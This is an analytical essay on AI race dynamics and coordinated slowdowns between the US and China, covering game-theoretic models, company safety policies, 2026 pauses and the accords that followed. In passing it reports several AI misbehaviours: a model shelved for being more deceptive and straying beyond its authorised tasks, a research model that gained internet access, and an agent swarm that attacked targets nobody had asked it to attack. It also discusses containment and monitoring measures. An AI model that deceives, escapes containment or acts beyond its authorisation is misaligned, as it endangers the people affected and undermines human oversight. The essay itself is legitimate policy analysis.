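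Tan's conclusion holds if a state's restraint doesn't influence its rival, and Fudenberg and Koh's holds if the rival sees that restraint in time and agrees about the danger. The RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon is closer to the second case. It allows stable cooperation when the risks outweigh the benefits of being first. Tan attributes this different result to the fact that the RAND model's players decide before the race has begun.

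The United States and China probably fit the more hopeful models better now than they would during an intelligence explosion. Neither is known to be about to deploy a superintelligence, so each would still have time to respond if the other cheated. As deployment gets closer, a secret advance could become decisive before anyone discovered it. Tan also predicts that, even with good monitoring, rivals will stay calm while both are far from the finish, but a follower that sees the leader about to win will deploy an unsafe system to prevent it.

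Time alone would not be enough to make rivals slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a government that thinks the hazard is low will race even if it can observe its rival perfectly. Nothing in the models makes two governments agree about the hazard, and their beliefs could differ widely because nobody has measured it. A state that sees its rival stop could also decide that this is its best chance to win, which is rational if it expects victory to be worth more than the danger.

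### What verification would have to reveal

Inspectors would have to examine the systems that developers use internally to learn how capable those systems are and whether they are speeding up research. The delay between building a system and revealing it is what matters in the pacing model, and counting public releases does not shorten that delay.

Proving that a country has stopped is harder than proving that it has broken a promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's stopping model, news that a rival has stopped is always true, but a real government could close one project and move the work to another. Plan A's audits of data centres are meant to prevent this, though they can rule out a large secret project only if inspectors can account for nearly all the chips.

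Inspectors must also find a violation early enough for the other country to catch up. In Gan's example, the critical period is 6.9 months. If inspectors took four months to find a secret project and the other country took another four to restart its own research, the agreement would offer little protection even if inspectors caught every violation. The acceptable delay would shrink as the stock of chips grew.

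A rival needs to know some things that inspectors cannot check. An audit can show that a data centre is idle today, but not whether the government believes superintelligence is dangerous or will still believe it after an election or a change of leader. Sharing evidence about failures of control might help, because it could bring the two sides' estimates of the danger closer together.

Gan's model leaves out the risks of openness. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare partly because the transparency needed to check an agreement can weaken a country's security. Inspectors who visit to assess how capable a system is might also learn how it works, and a register of data centres would give a rival a list of targets.

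## What developers and governments have done under competition

By December 2026 the leading companies and both governments had made some of the choices these models describe. Their conduct gives some evidence on whether developers relax precautions when rivals are close and whether rivals slow down together.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the safeguards for its most dangerous models, allowing it to lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that such a release had happened, publicly announce the change to its requirements and judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

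OpenAI reasoned that its own safeguards would prevent less harm if a rival's system had none. That makes sense for misuse, since refusing to help with a cyberattack achieves less if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. It makes less sense for loss of control, because a second system that escapes its developers' control is a new danger even if another has already escaped.

The clause could also let standards fall in steps, with OpenAI lowering its own each time the least careful developer did. In Polborn's model, competition makes every developer as reckless as the most reckless one, and OpenAI promised only to be less reckless than that. The condition about overall risk limits such changes, but OpenAI itself would judge whether a change met it. The clause is evidence only of what the company was prepared to do. It may also be out of date, since Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its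 safety rules* (2026) that the company was revising its safety rules.

Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

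This is the clearest case of a developer loosening a safety commitment and naming its rivals as the reason. It also fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is. But a company that wants to drop a promise for other reasons, such as revenue, could give the same explanation. A company that drops a promise to pause may also take just as much care with each model as before.

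### Delays and pauses in 2026

Later that year, both companies held back work while they were close competitors:

| Start, 2026 | Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Two weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| October | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November |
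| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI's next flagship arrived between two and seven weeks after the shelved model was due. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis ranked first. OpenAI therefore accepted a delay while competing with a close rival, although releasing a model that deceives its users might also have lost it customers.

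The September pause came after a research model gained limited internet access, a containment failure that OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, is stronger evidence of caution because the company says no incident prompted it. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January to allow time to improve the model's alignment and protect its trained parameters from theft.

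Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where, he said, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead.

### How much a six-week delay changes

The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, or between one and two hours for each day of delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the project adds that this estimate is probably slightly too low.

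The effect is small because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its staff can keep developing better methods and use them when pretraining begins. Customers may wait six weeks longer for the next model, but the company's research should fall behind by much less. The delay therefore reduces Anthropic's lead by less than Amodei's comparison suggests.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help build better ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities. Lifland gives these median estimates, with wide uncertainty, for waits that apply throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research:

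| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which is stricter than Amodei's proposal. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a much longer slowdown, so it might tend to find the company's measures too small. But it welcomes the waiting period, and its reason for discounting the pretraining delay is convincing. The 14-day wait is only an experiment, and Anthropic could drop it as it dropped its promise to pause.

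### Does restraint cost the companies anything?

A rival learns most from restraint that a company would not have chosen for profit. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A company in first place has an obvious interest in a rule that slows everyone equally. Amodei described one advantage of coordinated pacing as not requiring developers to give up their commercial position or the United States to give up its lead.

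Investors do not seem to have reacted badly to the November announcement. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, but they rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to something else or may have expected worse.

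Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic must also race towards superintelligence to stay ahead, which pushes its competitors to do the same. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

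### Proposals to slow down together

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter that asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

Amodei took up the idea on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for two reasons. The first was that AI systems had been speeding up the development of their successors since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

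His plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, the governments of those democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step and has begun working with such evaluators. The second step would need help from governments, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law.

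The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night, according to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, had come out against slowing down two days earlier. However, a company can agree publicly without acting on it. OpenAI and Anthropic paused at different times, and neither gave the other's restraint as its reason.

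The day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the metric.

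Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it much better at predicting text. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, rivals can compare their systems on a single scale, but the two companies most willing to pace have not yet agreed on one.

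### What the plans assume about China

Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls, and he welcomed the American decision to set up an incident hotline with Beijing. By Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers the objection that China would catch up by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

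Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger, but he puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If China kept its pace, a slowdown of a year or two would use up the whole lead. Keeping the lead therefore depends on chip controls to slow China as well, or on an agreement.

Lifland thinks AI development needs to slow down for many years, and that this will probably require a deal with China. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei and Aschenbrenner rely on a lead to provide time, whereas Lifland treats the situation more like a trust dilemma, in which one side's visible restraint might persuade the other to negotiate.

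Anthropic's *2028* describes safety talks with China as most likely to succeed in a future where America has already defended its advantage in computing power. But a Chinese government that expected to negotiate from permanent weakness would have little reason to help bring that future about.

Some American critics, such as Leavy in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), think the plan favours China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities such a lead would cover, and how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination.

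### The Chinese response

In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and the use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ...". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that the ministry treated one executive's blog post as though it were White House policy.

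Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, saw a contradiction in Amodei accepting that pacing will eventually require China's cooperation while wanting to slow China down and widen the American lead in the meantime. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted in an article reprinted as Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that he was partly wrong, but the AI Futures Project's estimate suggests that the error was small.

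These comments all appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, so they are better evidence of Beijing's public message than of what Chinese experts think in private. The charge of containment is still partly fair, because Amodei openly wants to hold China back. But his fear of losing control may also be sincere, since someone who feared both dangers might propose the same plan.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of stopping, one side stops once it sees that its rival has stopped. The proposal to slow down that Chinese officials saw came with a request to cut off China's chip supply, so they had little reason to read it as restraint. The delays in the table are all American. Z.ai's next flagship was also reportedly delayed, but not voluntarily.

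### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to four layers of supervision for their most advanced models:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
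- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the results and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Outside auditors could make later promises to slow down easier to trust. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord also doesn't address the speed of AI development, which is why Gan's model predicts it will have no effect on the race. Huang, who had opposed slowing down, was able to sign it.

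According to Parekh, in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Its reliance on voluntary restraint is therefore a choice, though removing a model from sale does not stop its developer from using it for research.

### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

The two governments made their own agreement during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, when he and Trump set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Officials had discussed AI during trade talks the weekend before, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. The White House called the new dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said both sides had agreed to use that term, but Xinhua's *China,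 U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) kept to "artificial intelligence".

The agreement left the most practical questions open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither side had explained which incidents would call for a warning or what it would contain. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by 17 November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

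American officials quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said it must not drift towards global governance, as Stan reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Less than a week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star. China publicly approved of the dialogue, as The Express Tribune reports in *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). As the follower, however, China has little to lose by showing support, since any agreement that slowed both sides would also stop the leader from pulling further ahead.

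Treasury Secretary Bessent described the dialogue in more detail on 10 November. He said the US and China would keep competing but had to reduce the risks together, and that they would share methods for testing AI (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, where Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

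After the meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a rule could make a crisis less dangerous, but it limits how armed forces use AI, not how fast anyone develops it.

It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since September. Both governments had promised a session by November, and it was still due two days before the Shenzhen summit. The leaders' conversation there was not the technical exchange on testing that Bessent had described. If that exchange takes place, it could help the two governments agree on how dangerous advanced AI is. As the governments have described them, neither the dialogue nor the warning channel would let either country see how advanced the other's unreleased systems are.
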